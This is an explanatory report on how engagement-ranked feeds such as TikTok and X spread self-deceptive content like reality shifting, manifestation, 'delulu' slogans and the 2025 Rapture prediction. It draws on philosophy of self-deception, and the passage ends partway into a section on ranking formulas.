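# Recommendation feeds and self-deceptive content: how engagement ranking spreads it and what it does to users' beliefs

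## What is an engagement-ranked feed, and what makes content self-deceptive?

A social media feed is the stream of posts or videos that appears when someone opens an app such as Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. On the large platforms, software called a recommender system chooses and orders the items using predictions about each user. It mostly predicts engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as watching, liking, commenting, sharing and returning to the app. An engagement-ranked feed puts the items with the highest predicted engagement first.

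Some content on these feeds encourages people to believe something because it is pleasant to believe. A creator might tell viewers that they can move their consciousness into a fictional world (reality shifting), that the universe will give them whatever they picture (manifestation), or that the video itself reached them as a sign. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people come to believe what they want to be true, which they call self-deception. Their work helps distinguish this content from similar content.

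### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

A platform company wants advertising revenue and users who keep coming back, but neither goal is much help in deciding which of two videos to show a particular person next. Platforms use engagement to decide instead, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* defines as any score that depends only on what the user does from moment to moment. Its great advantage is that every item in the feed produces a result almost at once, but it is still a stand-in for what the company wants and for what users enjoy. Platforms could ask people after each item whether they liked it, but researchers writing for the Institute knew of none that does. On TikTok, one video fills the screen until the user swipes, so the company learns, without asking, how long each person was willing to watch each video.

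TikTok describes a similar system, which scores each candidate video by how likely the user is to interact with it and puts the highest-scoring videos in the feed. The interactions it lists include finishing a video, sharing it and tapping its soundtrack. It does not list accuracy, although moderators and automated filters separately remove or hold back material that breaks the company's rules. The system therefore gets much the same signal from a viewer who finishes a manifestation video because they take it seriously and one who finishes it for a laugh.

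Modern feeds also don't depend much on friends. In the 2000s, Facebook and Twitter users saw posts from the accounts they had chosen to see. Resharing then let a post spread from person to person and reach people who had never heard of its author, and Twitter worked roughly this way until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. TikTok's For You feed mostly does without the social network and can show anyone's video to anyone if the predicted engagement is high enough.

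The older platforms have followed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, viewing content from friends. Short videos from strangers have mostly replaced it. Meta calls these videos "unconnected" content, and calls posts from accounts the user has friended or followed "connected" content. The court attributed the change partly to faster mobile data, better recommendation software and friend lists full of people users no longer care about. Users had also moved their own news into private group chats, which left the platforms with fewer friends' posts to show.

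These figures come from Meta's internal data, and Meta had a reason to offer them because the case depended on whether its apps still occupied a separate market for keeping up with friends. The court accepted the figures. In August 2026, Meta made the same point to an appeals court, saying that friends supply less than 15% of the posts in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

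In a feed of friends' posts, users have chosen the friends, but new TikTok users make no such choice. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that the app starts by inferring interests from implicit signals such as watching time, which gives people less explicit control over what they see. Viewers can also check a friend's claims in ways they can't check a stranger's. If a friend says the universe sent her a new job, they can ask her about it, and they may already know that she applied for forty jobs.

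### How can anyone deceive themselves?

Philosophers disagree about nearly every aspect of self-deception, including its definition. At a minimum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), some motivation or emotion leads a person to acquire and keep what seems to be a false belief despite contrary evidence, and the person may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth.

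The traditional approach models self-deception on one person deceiving another. When Alice deceives Bob, she knows her claim is false and tries to make him believe it. Deceiving herself in the same way looks impossible for two reasons, which philosophers call the static and dynamic paradoxes. In the static paradox, she would have to believe the claim and its opposite at the same time. In the dynamic paradox, she would have to trick herself without noticing, and tricks seldom work on people who know how they are done.

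Intentionalists accept the comparison anyway and hold that people do deceive themselves on purpose. This explains why we blame self-deceivers and why their beliefs seem different from honest mistakes. The best-known version is Donald Davidson's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, Davidson asks us to imagine a mind that is "not wholly integrated". A person can believe a proposition and also believe its negation without putting the two together and believing a contradiction. This requires a boundary between the two beliefs, but no second agent in the mind to do the deceiving. On this view, the unwelcome belief motivates the deception. For example, a Nazi official's recognition that his work implicates him in evil gives him a reason to persuade himself otherwise.

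There seems to be little reason to posit the boundary except that it removes the paradox. Other intentionalists spread the process over time, so that nobody has to believe and disbelieve the same thing at once. In one of their examples, a corrupt official plants false diary entries, forgets having done so, and a year later believes them. In another, an atheist decides that believing in God is the best bet and practises until the belief comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most everyday self-deception does not look so planned. But the atheist's method is fairly close to the advice in manifestation videos, which is to repeat an affirmation and act as if it were already true.

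The philosopher Alfred Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, thinks the whole comparison with lying is a mistake. To be deceived, in one ordinary sense, is just to believe something false. What makes it self-deception is that a desire has skewed the person's handling of the evidence, and this can happen without any plan. Mele describes four routes:

- **Negative misinterpretation.** Don's article gets a rejection. He hopes the journal was wrong, decides that the referees missed a subtle point, and sees only weeks later that they were right.
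- **Positive misinterpretation.** Sid is in love with Roz. She refuses to date him and reminds him about her boyfriend, and he takes this as playing hard to get.
- **Selective attention.** Ann's thoughts slide elsewhere whenever the signs of her husband's affair come to mind.
- **Selective evidence-gathering.** A historian who hopes that Plato shared her view scours the texts for support and overlooks rather obvious passages against it.

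Mele then gives four conditions that are together sufficient for self-deception: the belief is false; the person treats relevant data in a motivationally biased way; that treatment causes the belief, and not through a freak chain of events; and the person's evidence favours the opposite conclusion. He does not require the last condition in every case, because someone who gathers evidence selectively may end up with evidence that favours the false belief.

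As evidence that desire can do this, Mele cites an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article alleging that caffeine caused a breast disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, and less convinced than the men. Among the men, heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. In a study where the alleged hazards were modest, the gap between the two groups of women disappeared. Everyone had the same information, so the natural explanation is that the threatened women read it more critically or less carefully, though not necessarily on purpose. But the experiment measured only doubt about an unwelcome claim, so it doesn't show that desire can produce a lasting belief in a pleasant one.

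Critics have asked Mele why desire biases belief only sometimes. He answers that it depends on how bad each kind of mistake seems to the person. A chocolate lover will want a lot of evidence before believing that exploited farmers grew the cocoa, but less if he works for a fair-trade organisation and would look foolish for wrongly denying it. A teenager may see no harm at all in wrongly believing in manifestation. Critics also object that some self-deceivers must know the truth, such as a student who insists she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results and avoids her teacher. Mele replies that a suspicion is enough to explain her behaviour. This seems right for many cases, though some philosophers maintain that the most conflicted self-deceivers do know the truth.

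The biologist Robert Trivers told Scientific American, in *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, that he was puzzled in the 1970s about why people deceive themselves, until he realised that fooling oneself might make it easier to fool others. People who believe their own false story have nothing to hide, so they may not sweat or look shifty as a knowing liar might. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) developed the proposal and suggested that one person can be both deceiver and deceived because mental processes, such as conscious and unconscious memory, can work separately.

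Direct evidence took decades to appear and is fairly slight. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes a study that followed almost 1,000 Australian high school boys for two years. Boys who were overconfident about their athletic ability became more popular, but those who were overconfident about their intelligence did not. Popularity is also not quite the same as persuading people. The idea still matters for feeds because a creator who sincerely believes in a method might well be more convincing than one who is pretending.

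### A working definition

Mele's account is the easiest to apply to videos because one can examine how a video encourages people to treat the evidence, without guessing at hidden intentions. Content is self-deceptive if it invites viewers to adopt a belief because it is desirable and to discount evidence against it.

Both parts matter, because plenty of content makes pleasant claims and some of those claims are true. The second part usually shows in how a video or its community handles failure. The journalist Abi Millar (2024) found commenters under manifestation videos complaining that they weren't getting emails back from their dream jobs, and one who concluded from years of failure that "something is wrong with me". If a failed wish always means that the wisher did it badly, no failure can count against the method. Don's excuse about the referees worked the same way, but here the content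 supplies the excuse. A video that presents its own arrival as a sign encourages the opposite error, which was Sid's. The video appeared because the recommender system predicted that this person would watch, but the viewer is supposed to take it as a message from the universe.

The definition covers content that invites self-deception, whether or not viewers accept the invitation. It also leaves out unwelcome beliefs. For example, a jealous husband may convince himself on little evidence that his wife is having an affair. Philosophers call this twisted self-deception. Frightening videos might affect people in a similar way, but they would need separate treatment.

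Lying is different because liars don't believe what they tell others. A creator who sells manifestation courses without believing in manifestation is lying, but their videos could be identical to a sincere creator's and equally self-deceptive. Ordinary misinformation doesn't have to appeal to anyone's desires. For example, a man who mishears the forecast and tells his friend it will be sunny misleads her by accident. Fiction and play involve imagining things without having to believe them. A minority of philosophers think that self-deceivers are also only pretending, which blurs this last distinction, but it works for most videos.

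In psychiatry, a delusion is a fixed false belief that comes with a mental disorder and holds firm against almost any evidence. No one can diagnose it from a video that a person liked. Self-deceivers tend to waver more. They have suspicions, avoid awkward facts and sometimes, like Don, come to see that they were wrong.

Religious faith is the hardest of these to distinguish from self-deception. People hold religious beliefs for many reasons, including upbringing, testimony and argument, and some of those beliefs are uncomfortable, so a claim is not self-deceptive merely because it is supernatural. But religious content can still be self-deceptive. Millar came across posts promising that a large sum of money was on its way to anyone who typed "Amen". These posts seem self-deceptive, and each typed "Amen" also counts as engagement.

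Many participants would reject the label "self-deceptive". *Understanding Reality Shifting as a New Online-based Spiritual Practice* (van Rijn and van Rijn, 2024) draws on interviews with more than twenty people who practise reality shifting. It treats shifting as a spiritual practice and neither accepts nor denies its claims. One interviewee liked their ordinary life and wanted to shift "just to relax a bit". Such people may not be deceiving themselves. Self-deceivers typically deny it, but it would be unfair to treat a denial as proof, because then nothing could clear the person. The definition concerns how someone holds a belief, particularly what they do when evidence goes against it, and not their character or intelligence.

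### Hard cases

"Delulu", from "delusional", began as an insult for obsessive K-pop fans. Merriam-Webster's entry for *delulu* now includes a second sense, a bold and often joyful confidence in one's ambitions. Most people who post "delulu is the solulu" (delusion is the solution) are making fun of themselves. These jokes are not self-deceptive content, because they aren't meant to make anyone believe anything, and they may help a shy teenager smile at a crush. But Millar also describes an influencer who used the same slogan as a caption while assuring her followers that the universe answers their questions, and added that she had "never seen a version of delusion that doesn't work". Her video is self-deceptive content because it encourages viewers to believe these claims, so the slogan alone doesn't show whether a post is self-deceptive.

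A vivid daydream is easier to classify. Someone who spends an hour imagining life at a school for wizards, and knows they are imagining it, has acquired no false belief, however absorbing the hour was. A video that teaches people to daydream more vividly isn't self-deceptive either. But if the video adds that the school is a real place the viewer has now visited, and that doubts are merely obstacles to getting there, it meets the definition, even though the viewer may be doing exactly the same thing.

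Motivational speeches exaggerate, and their audiences want to believe them. People often hold flattering beliefs even without such encouragement. Mele cites a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. But confidence can affect performance, so "you can do this" may become truer when people believe it, and a good coach will also tell the team what went wrong last week. A speech becomes self-deceptive when it encourages people to ignore their results, for instance by treating a run of rejected applications as unreal or as proof that success is near. Some speeches will be borderline.

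Suppose a woman watches videos about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), decides she has it, and a careful clinical assessment later confirms it. On Mele's account she is not self-deceived in believing she has ADHD, because the belief is true. But Mele allows that there may still be self-deception in her case if she wanted an explanation for her troubles and so dwelt on the symptoms that fitted and skipped the ones that did not. Or she may have weighed the evidence sensibly and used the videos as a reason to see a doctor. We can't tell from the diagnosis which of these happened. And if a video's creator tells every viewer to trust the feeling of recognition and disregard any doctor who disagrees, the video is still self-deceptive content, even for the viewers who turn out to be right.

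## What do people in these trends do and believe?

### Reality shifting

Shifters call the ordinary world their current reality, or CR, and the world they want to visit their desired reality, or DR. Most DRs come from fiction. Hogwarts, the school for wizards in the Harry Potter books, is a favourite, and many young women report going there as the girlfriend of Draco Malfoy, one of the books' bullies. Other shifters prefer Star Wars, the Marvel films or Japanese cartoons. Some want only to visit a version of this world with one difference, such as having no racism.

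Two papers describe reality shifting in detail. *Reality shifting* (Somer, Cardeña and colleagues, 2021) reviewed accounts that shifters had posted online. Van Rijn and van Rijn supplemented their interviews with two questionnaires that shifters had written and run on the Reddit forum r/shiftingrealities in early 2022, which drew 621 and 371 responses.

Most shifters explain how they could get to Hogwarts by appealing to the multiverse, the idea that our universe is one of very many. They reason that if there are infinitely many universes, one of them matches the Harry Potter books and contains a version of the shifter. Her awareness then only has to move to that version, while her body stays where it is. In the second questionnaire, 81.7% of respondents held this view. Another 8.4% thought that consciousness makes reality, so a shifter rebuilds the world around her instead of leaving it.

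The multiverse argument has two weak steps. Infinitely many universes needn't include every imaginable one, just as the infinitely many even numbers include no odd ones, so there may be no universe in which wands work. Even if there were one, it wouldn't follow that anyone's awareness could travel there. Somer and colleagues note that under multiverse theory in physics, individuals have no power to create realities, and that some physicists distrust the theory because nobody could prove it false. Some shifters also cite a declassified 1983 CIA document that outlines a way of using hypnosis and sound to bring on out-of-body states, but an intelligence agency's interest in a method is little evidence that it works.

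A shifter usually begins with a script, which is a description of the desired reality (DR). One interviewee's script specified only the Harry Potter world in the 2020s, without Harry Potter. Others describe the shifter's own hair colour, friends and perfume, and the events of the visit. Many scripts also contain safety rules, such as a word that brings the shifter straight home, a rule that the shifter can't feel pain, or a set ratio between time there and time here. People share templates online and argue about ethics, such as whether scripting a character to fall in love with you takes away his free will.

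Next, the shifter might prepare by meditating, tidying the bedroom or rewatching scenes from the relevant film before trying a method. In the raven method, probably the most popular, she lies in bed with her arms and legs spread and counts to 100, pausing every few numbers to say something like "I have shifted" while she pictures the DR in as much detail as she can. In the Alice in Wonderland method, she imagines sitting against a tree until someone from the DR runs past, then chasing that person down a rabbit hole. In the pillow method, she writes affirmations on paper, repeats them and sleeps with the paper under her pillow. Experienced shifters tend to mix these methods or make up their own.

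Many of them play "subliminals" at the same time. These are recordings of spoken affirmations that have been sped up and buried under music, supposedly so that the listener absorbs them without noticing. People use subliminals for much more than shifting. Yalcinkaya's *Reality shifting* (2024), a magazine feature, mentions some who hope to get clearer skin or unlimited money.

While she waits, the shifter watches for "symptoms" that a shift is near. Common ones include tingling, heaviness, floating, itching and ringing in the ears. Someone who lies still at bedtime and pays close attention to her body could feel most of these for ordinary reasons. Shifters also look for signs during the day, especially "angel numbers", which are repeated digits such as 222. They also count "mini-shifts", which may last only seconds or take them to a reality where only the bedroom wallpaper differs. A beginner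 can therefore seem to be making a good deal of progress without ever having reached the reality she wants, such as Hogwarts.

Many shifters believe that while their awareness is elsewhere, at Hogwarts for example, a part of their consciousness called a "clone" carries on with normal life until they return. Shifters disagree about whether the clone exists and whether it takes instructions. It matters most to people who don't plan to return. They call leaving for good "respawning", a word that video game players use for coming back after a character dies. Yalcinkaya describes respawning as essentially ending one's life here, but an interviewee who hoped to do it told van Rijn and van Rijn that "your previous incarnation stays alive in this CR [current reality]". The two researchers found discussions of suicide on shifting forums, but they urge extreme caution about inferring any link.

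Most people who try to shift say they have never managed it. About two-thirds of respondents to one questionnaire, and four-fifths in the other, had not yet shifted. Others report long stays in another reality. WSOC-TV's *Tiktokers say they're 'shifting' to different realities. What does that mean?* quotes Djanique Isarin, a creator who says she has spent almost eight years in a Marvel reality, where she and the god Loki have three children. People can also become attached to a desired reality (DR) without shifting to it. One interviewee had never fully shifted but described a loving relationship with a person in their DR, whom they felt they knew better than the original story allowed.

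Somer and colleagues compare the experience of successful shifters to hypnosis, absorbing daydreams and lucid dreaming, in which a sleeper realises that she is dreaming. Shifters tend to resent these comparisons. Brianna Gorski, another creator in the WSOC-TV report, calls lucid dreaming fun but "just that, a dream", and says that shifting means living in a real place. Van Rijn and van Rijn find it unimaginative to dismiss shifting as a fad based on daydreaming, because shifters have built a spiritual practice with its own debates and traditions. That seems fair, but the psychologists could still be right about what shifters experience.

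Not all shifters insist on the literal claim, either. A moderator of the Reddit forum told newcomers that "it is possible to go to another world, whether real or not". On the first questionnaire, 500 of the 621 respondents ticked "it's fun" as a reason for shifting, and 427 ticked "it's a way to escape" (they could choose more than one). Somer and colleagues quote a student who wanted a break from exam season. Another commenter hated most of her CR.

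All of these percentages come from weak surveys. The respondents were volunteers from a single forum, and the shifters who wrote the questions had no training in surveys. People who tried the raven method twice and got bored had little reason to be on the forum, so the real failure rate may be higher. A successful shift also brings some status, so people have a reason to exaggerate. In the first questionnaire, 76.6% of respondents were aged 13 to 19, but the interviewees, from the same forum, were all over 18, so the interviews leave out many of the people who seem most typical. Somer and colleagues did not try to estimate how many people shift, and they called their own reading of shifters' motives impressionistic.

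It is also unclear how well any of this describes TikTok. Many shifters elsewhere regard TikTok as a place full of misinformation about shifting.

### Manifestation, lucky girls and "delulu"

Shifting and manifestation both descend from New Thought, a movement that began in nineteenth-century America. Its teachers believed that a person's state of mind can change the physical world almost without limit. Early figures such as Phineas Quimby and Mary Baker Eddy focused mainly on illness, which the movement blamed on wrong thinking. Later teachers applied the same idea to money.

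Neville Goddard, who died in 1972, is probably the New Thought author with the largest following among today's shifters and manifesters. His books tell of ordinary people who imagined what they wanted and then received a surprise inheritance, or ran into an old friend who now had business connections. A Reddit forum about him had 180,000 subscribers when van Rijn and van Rijn wrote. The bestseller *The Secret* and the television host Oprah Winfrey took similar ideas to a much larger audience.

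In Goddard's writing, wishes nearly always come true through a believable chain of events. Believers can easily find confirmation, because some people do inherit money and most people eventually run into an old friend. Later authors dropped the chain of events. In 1999 Cynthia Sue Larson published a book about sudden jumps between realities, in which objects vanish or history changes slightly. Between 2014 and 2017 a Reddit forum on "dimensional jumping" taught people to move permanently to a better version of their lives. Its moderators closed it, complaining that it had become too popular and that too many members took the idea literally, although they had encouraged a literal reading themselves. Reality shifting became popular a few years later and added fictional destinations such as Hogwarts.

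People who practise manifestation try to bring about what they want in this world. They often speak of a "law of attraction", the idea that positive thoughts attract good things. The "law of assumption", which comes from Goddard's teaching, goes further. *Delusion found its way into our hearts in 2023* (Diallo, 2023) explains it as the idea that you must assume you already have something in order to bring it into existence.

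This amounts to an instruction to disregard contrary evidence. Under the law of assumption, a woman who wants to manifest her rent should think of it as already paid, and treat a letter from her landlord as a distraction rather than as evidence about whether the method is working. Manifesters also have phrases for disappointments. Young reports in *Manifestation* (2023) that they may describe themselves as "not yet in complete vibrational alignment" with a goal, meaning that they don't yet give off energy at the same frequency as the thing they want. Nobody can measure this frequency. A religious version is that God's delays are not God's denials.

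"Lucky girl syndrome" spread at the start of 2023 and has less theory behind it. A lucky girl acts as if she is lucky and expects this to make her lucky. The trend had its own song, in which the singer says that all good things come to her. A cheerful person may well notice more opportunities, so the advice isn't always bad. But a lucky girl who remembers good events, such as a free coffee, and forgets bad ones, such as a parking fine, will think the method works whether or not it does.

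Diallo saw one such video on her For You feed on 16 January 2023. It promised that "things are about to get really good for you right now", and she bookmarked it. When she went back eleven months later, it had 3.2 million views and almost ten thousand comments, many of them variations on "I claim". Her year had not been as magical as the video suggested, but she had gone on saving similar videos every month. She also describes tarot readings that open by telling viewers that the message is for them if they are seeing it. Thousands of commenters accept the same reading, including predictions about whether an ex will get in touch.

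"Delulu is the solulu" became a general slogan in August 2023, when the TikTok creator Moses Wong posted a video saying that being delusional is a key to happiness in his generation. The slogan soon appeared on T-shirts. Later that year, a television presenter asked the singer Reneé Rapp about her sudden success, and her answer, "Um delusion", also went viral. Rapp may have been joking, and confidence may have helped her. But presenters seldom interview equally confident singers who never found an audience, so viewers hear about delusion mostly from people who succeeded.

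The slogan contains nothing about vibrations or the universe, but Diallo finds that the new "delusional" influencers preach something almost identical to the law of assumption.

### The Rapture of September 2025

Shifters and manifesters rarely give a date for what they expect to happen. But in 2025, a Christian prediction with a specific date spread across TikTok, so everyone could see whether it came true.

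The Rapture is the belief that Jesus will descend from heaven at any moment and take all true believers up with him, including those who have already died (Almond, *What is the rapture*, 2025). In June 2025, a South African named Joshua Mhlakela said on Centtwinz TV, a podcast hosted by Innocent Sadiki and Millicent Mashile, that the Rapture would happen on 23 and 24 September 2025. According to The Public Domain Review's *The End of the World as We (Didn’t) Know It* (2025), he said that Jesus had told him the dates in a dream in 2018, and that the chaos afterward would prevent the 2026 World Cup. News reports sometimes called Mhlakela a pastor, but Gizmodo's *On RaptureTok, Today Is the End of the World* (2025) notes that he called himself "a simple person".

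The dates fell on Rosh Hashanah, the Jewish new year, also known as the Feast of Trumpets. Mhlakela used this to turn the best-known objection to setting a date, Jesus's statement in the Bible that no one knows the day or hour, into support for his own date. The Gospel Coalition Africa's *RaptureTok another claim another miss* reports that he said the phrase refers to the Feast of Trumpets and that a Google search will confirm it.

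Within weeks, clips and commentary had spread from the podcast to TikTok, YouTube and X under the hashtag #RaptureTok. Reposts also reached Facebook groups with hundreds of thousands of members, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2025), and on the morning of 23 September Google searches for "rapture" outnumbered those for Taylor Swift. Most of the posts were jokes. Axios' *Why TikTok is freaking out over a Rapture* (2025) describes a woman who wrapped her own head and her dog's in tinfoil, and another who used the occasion to review her wardrobe. AP (2025) also found many more people mocking the claim than believing it. But the jokes still spread the predicted date, including to people who would never follow a preacher.

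Some believers in the Rapture posted survival tips or left notes for the people who would stay behind. Others reportedly quit their jobs or sold their homes and cars. The evidence for this comes mostly from people's own videos, and nobody seems to have checked how many sales took place. One woman told viewers "I know we're going home" in a video that got 1.1 million views, and promised to post an apology if the Rapture didn't happen.

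The prediction is a mixed case of self-deceptive content. It was very desirable to people who expected to go to heaven that week, but frightening to those who feared that they would stay behind. The Public Domain Review calls the whole episode an anxiety trend. Mhlakela's treatment of the verse fits the second half of the definition well, because it gave believers a reason to set aside evidence from their own scripture. By contrast, the woman who promised an apology was certain but said in advance what would show that she was wrong.

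September 24 passed without the predicted event, and believers returned to TikTok to express disappointment, confusion and anger. Mhlakela set new dates in early October, citing the Julian calendar, but the event did not happen then either.

### How large are the trends now?

The available figures are impressive but hard to compare:

| Material on TikTok | Total | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
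| #shiftingrealities | over 1.8 billion views | 2021 | Somer and colleagues |
| #shiftingrealities | over 9.7 billion views | undated | WSOC-TV |
| Posts on reality shifting | over 40 million | 2024 | van Rijn and van Rijn |
| Videos tagged "manifestation" | 34.6 billion views | May 2023 | Young |
| Moses Wong's "delulu" video | over 24 million views | December 2023 | Diallo |
| Posts under #Rapture | over 300,000 | September 2025 | Axios |

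A hashtag's view count adds up every view the tagged videos have ever had, so it keeps rising long after most people have lost interest. One enthusiast may account for thousands of views, and a view of a video mocking shifting counts as much as a view of a tutorial. The figures show that a great many people have come across these ideas, but they are weak evidence of how many people practise them this year.

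Reports on whether the trends are growing or shrinking rely mostly on impressions. In May 2024, Know Your Meme's *What Is 'Reality Shifting'?* (2024) reported that teenagers were shifting again after a pandemic-era peak. Yalcinkaya noticed the same revival two months later. TikTok's 2026 trend forecast for advertisers predicts the opposite, saying that "Fantasy is fading" and that #delulu now feels "more avoidant" than empowering. The market research firm YPulse repeated this in *TikTok is calling it* (2026), describing it as the end of the "delulu" era. Although TikTok has better data than anyone else, its forecast is weak evidence of a decline because it gives no usage figures and is meant to persuade companies to plan campaigns around the trends it names.

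There is even less information about AI-generated videos, and nobody appears to have measured how many shifting or manifestation videos are made with AI tools. Religion News Service's *RaptureTok shows how TikTok amplifies extreme corners of faith* (2025) mentions AI-generated images of Jesus hugging children displaced by floods in Texas, among other religious posts that stirred debate on the app.

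### Do they mean it?

View counts don't show who believes a trend and who is playing along, and it is often hard to tell from the videos either. During the Rapture episode, Yahoo (2025) reported that it was unclear how many posters were sincere. In *True believers, entertainers, and skeptical scholars*, Pippert, Furl and Marwick (2025) analysed 202 popular conspiracy videos by 153 TikTok creators, collected between May and September 2022. They wrote to every creator and received no replies. They also concluded that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to find out whether creators believed their own theories, so they studied how creators presented themselves.

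Some creators present themselves as true believers. They usually talk straight to the camera and often cite a personal experience. One bank teller became convinced of a child-trafficking theory after an older woman deposited large cheques at his branch. Other creators present themselves as entertainers and say they do it for fun. One explained the theory that mountains are the remains of giant trees, and said they didn't know whether they believed it but had enjoyed exploring it. Others present themselves as skeptical scholars who are only passing on information. One suggested that several celebrities had died young because they sold their souls to the devil, and told viewers to make up their own minds.

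Many videos mix these poses. One creator devoured popcorn while insisting that the megalodon, a giant prehistoric shark, still exists. The poses are also poor evidence of what creators believe. Someone who doesn't believe a claim has a reason to state it confidently, since confidence may attract more views than caution. Pippert and colleagues suspect that some disclaimers are there to stop TikTok from removing the video, so a creator who expresses doubt may still believe the claim.

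The researchers also classified 1,312 comments, taken from the top 20 under each video still available. About 58% were not skeptical, 16% were skeptical, and the rest were jokes, replies from the creator or comments that were otherwise unclear. Only 3% mocked the creator or the theory. Even the skeptics often argued the way the creator did, answering the creator's home research with their own. Pippert and colleagues call this a "generous epistemology", in which people respond to a claim with "yes, and" and let contradictory theories coexist.

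A viewer who opened the comments for a second opinion would mostly have found encouragement. But the 58% of commenters classed as "not skeptical" were not necessarily believers, since the category includes people who were merely surprised or who asked for another video. Top comments may also differ from the hundreds below them, and people who thought a video was silly may have swiped away without commenting.

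Some of this probably carries over to shifting and manifestation, since the sample already overlaps with them. It includes creators who offered to teach viewers how to jump across timelines, and one who guaranteed that most people watching were "chosen ones" with powerful spirit guides. Pippert and colleagues suggest that New Age content may follow the same pattern, though they did not test this. But most conspiracy theories are about wicked governments and hidden crimes, which few people would wish to be true. The sample was also in English, mostly American and now four years old.

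In both cases, money makes it harder to tell what people believe. Yalcinkaya mentions a "shifting oil" sold to young believers, and Etsy sellers offer tarot readings to find out what is stopping a customer from shifting.

Shifters are less credulous about each other than the conspiracy comments might suggest. Van Rijn and van Rijn found that one group may trust a veteran whom another considers a liar, and that shifters sometimes reject a success story because it conflicts with their theory of how scripts work. Some are prepared to find out whether they are wrong about the multiverse, and have proposed real tests. For example, a shifter could read a book in her DR that she has no access to here, then compare what she remembers with an actual copy. Others reply that such an experience can't be strictly proved.

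## How does a feed decide what to show next?

TikTok selected the "lucky girl" video that Diallo found on her For You feed from a huge number of videos. The company has published only an outline of how it makes such choices. But X (formerly Twitter) publishes much of the code behind its For You feed, and *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the system at one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. These two systems work in much the same way, and TikTok's outline is consistent with both.

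### Gathering candidates

The Chinese platform has billions of videos. Scoring each one carefully for every user would take too much computing, so the recommender system first runs a rough search that narrows them to a few million candidates. X keeps only a few thousand, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author worked through X's code with the help of AI.

X (2026) explains in its May 2026 documentation that these candidates come from a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows and a search across everyone else's posts. For the search, one model turns the user's history into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and another model does the same for each post. The system multiplies the two lists together number by number and adds up the results to measure how well they match. The posts that match best become candidates.

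The models learn these numbers from behaviour, so a video can match a user who has never shown interest in its topic. Someone who has finished a few lucid-dreaming videos may get a reality-shifting tutorial among her candidates without having heard of shifting, if people with similar histories also tended to watch such tutorials.

X then removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing words she has muted. If she has muted "manifestation", for example, X removes posts containing that word before scoring the rest.

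### Predicting actions and adding them up

For each remaining candidate, a model predicts how likely this particular user is to take each of a list of actions. X's May documentation lists fifteen, including liking, replying, sharing, following the author and lingering on the post. Four of them are bad signs: clicking "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The system then combines the predictions into one number:

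score(user, video) = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The company chooses the weights applied to the model's probabilities. Luo and colleagues report that the Chinese platform sets them according to its business goals. X gives the four bad signs negative weights, so a post that a user seems likely to report ranks lower.

In an invented example, a platform gives a weight of 1 to finishing a video, 2 to a like, 4 to a comment and 6 to a share. It has two candidate videos for a fifteen-year-old girl who has been watching clips about lucid dreaming. One is a reality-shifting tutorial, and the other is a sceptical explanation of why people think they have shifted.

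| Action | Weight | Tutorial: probability | Adds | Sceptical video: probability | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Like | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Share | 6 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| **Score** | | | **1.24** | | **0.73** |

The tutorial wins easily. It leads on every action, so only a negative weight could have put the sceptical video ahead. Suppose the platform also gives "not interested" a weight of −10, and the girl has a 6% chance of clicking it on the tutorial and a 0.5% chance on the sceptical video. The sceptical video then wins by 0.68 to 0.64, but it wins because tutorials irritate her, whether or not they are right.

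The formula has no term for whether anyone can visit Hogwarts or for how the girl will feel about the video next week. Truth and regret can affect the score only by changing one of the listed actions, for instance if she feels cheated and mutes the creator. X's classifiers for spam and rule-breaking mostly decide whether a post may appear at all. X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the ranking itself, so no programmer has written a rule there to treat medical claims, for example, with extra care. The model learns what is relevant from what people have engaged with before.

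### What the weights look like in practice

X left the weights out of its May documentation. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), dates the release of the working values to 13 August 2026. According to JOPR's reading of that release, the model now makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234.

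JOPR points out that the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done. This means some people were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are extremely rare, so their weight has to be large to matter. For example, if a viewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post and a 1 in 20 chance of liking it, the possible report takes 0.0234 off the score, which almost cancels the 0.025 that the possible like adds.

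The weights also change a lot. When Twitter first released its ranking formula in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet and 54 times as much as a like, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. A reply now counts ten times as much as a like. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that the company had already updated the file once by the time the Institute wrote about it, and that platforms adjust such weights frequently. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company was developing models to better predict how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) found it unclear how this would affect people's feeds. Any published set of weights describes one platform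 at one time. X's weights are a poor guide to TikTok's, where finishing a video probably matters more and copying a link less.

### Re-ordering for variety

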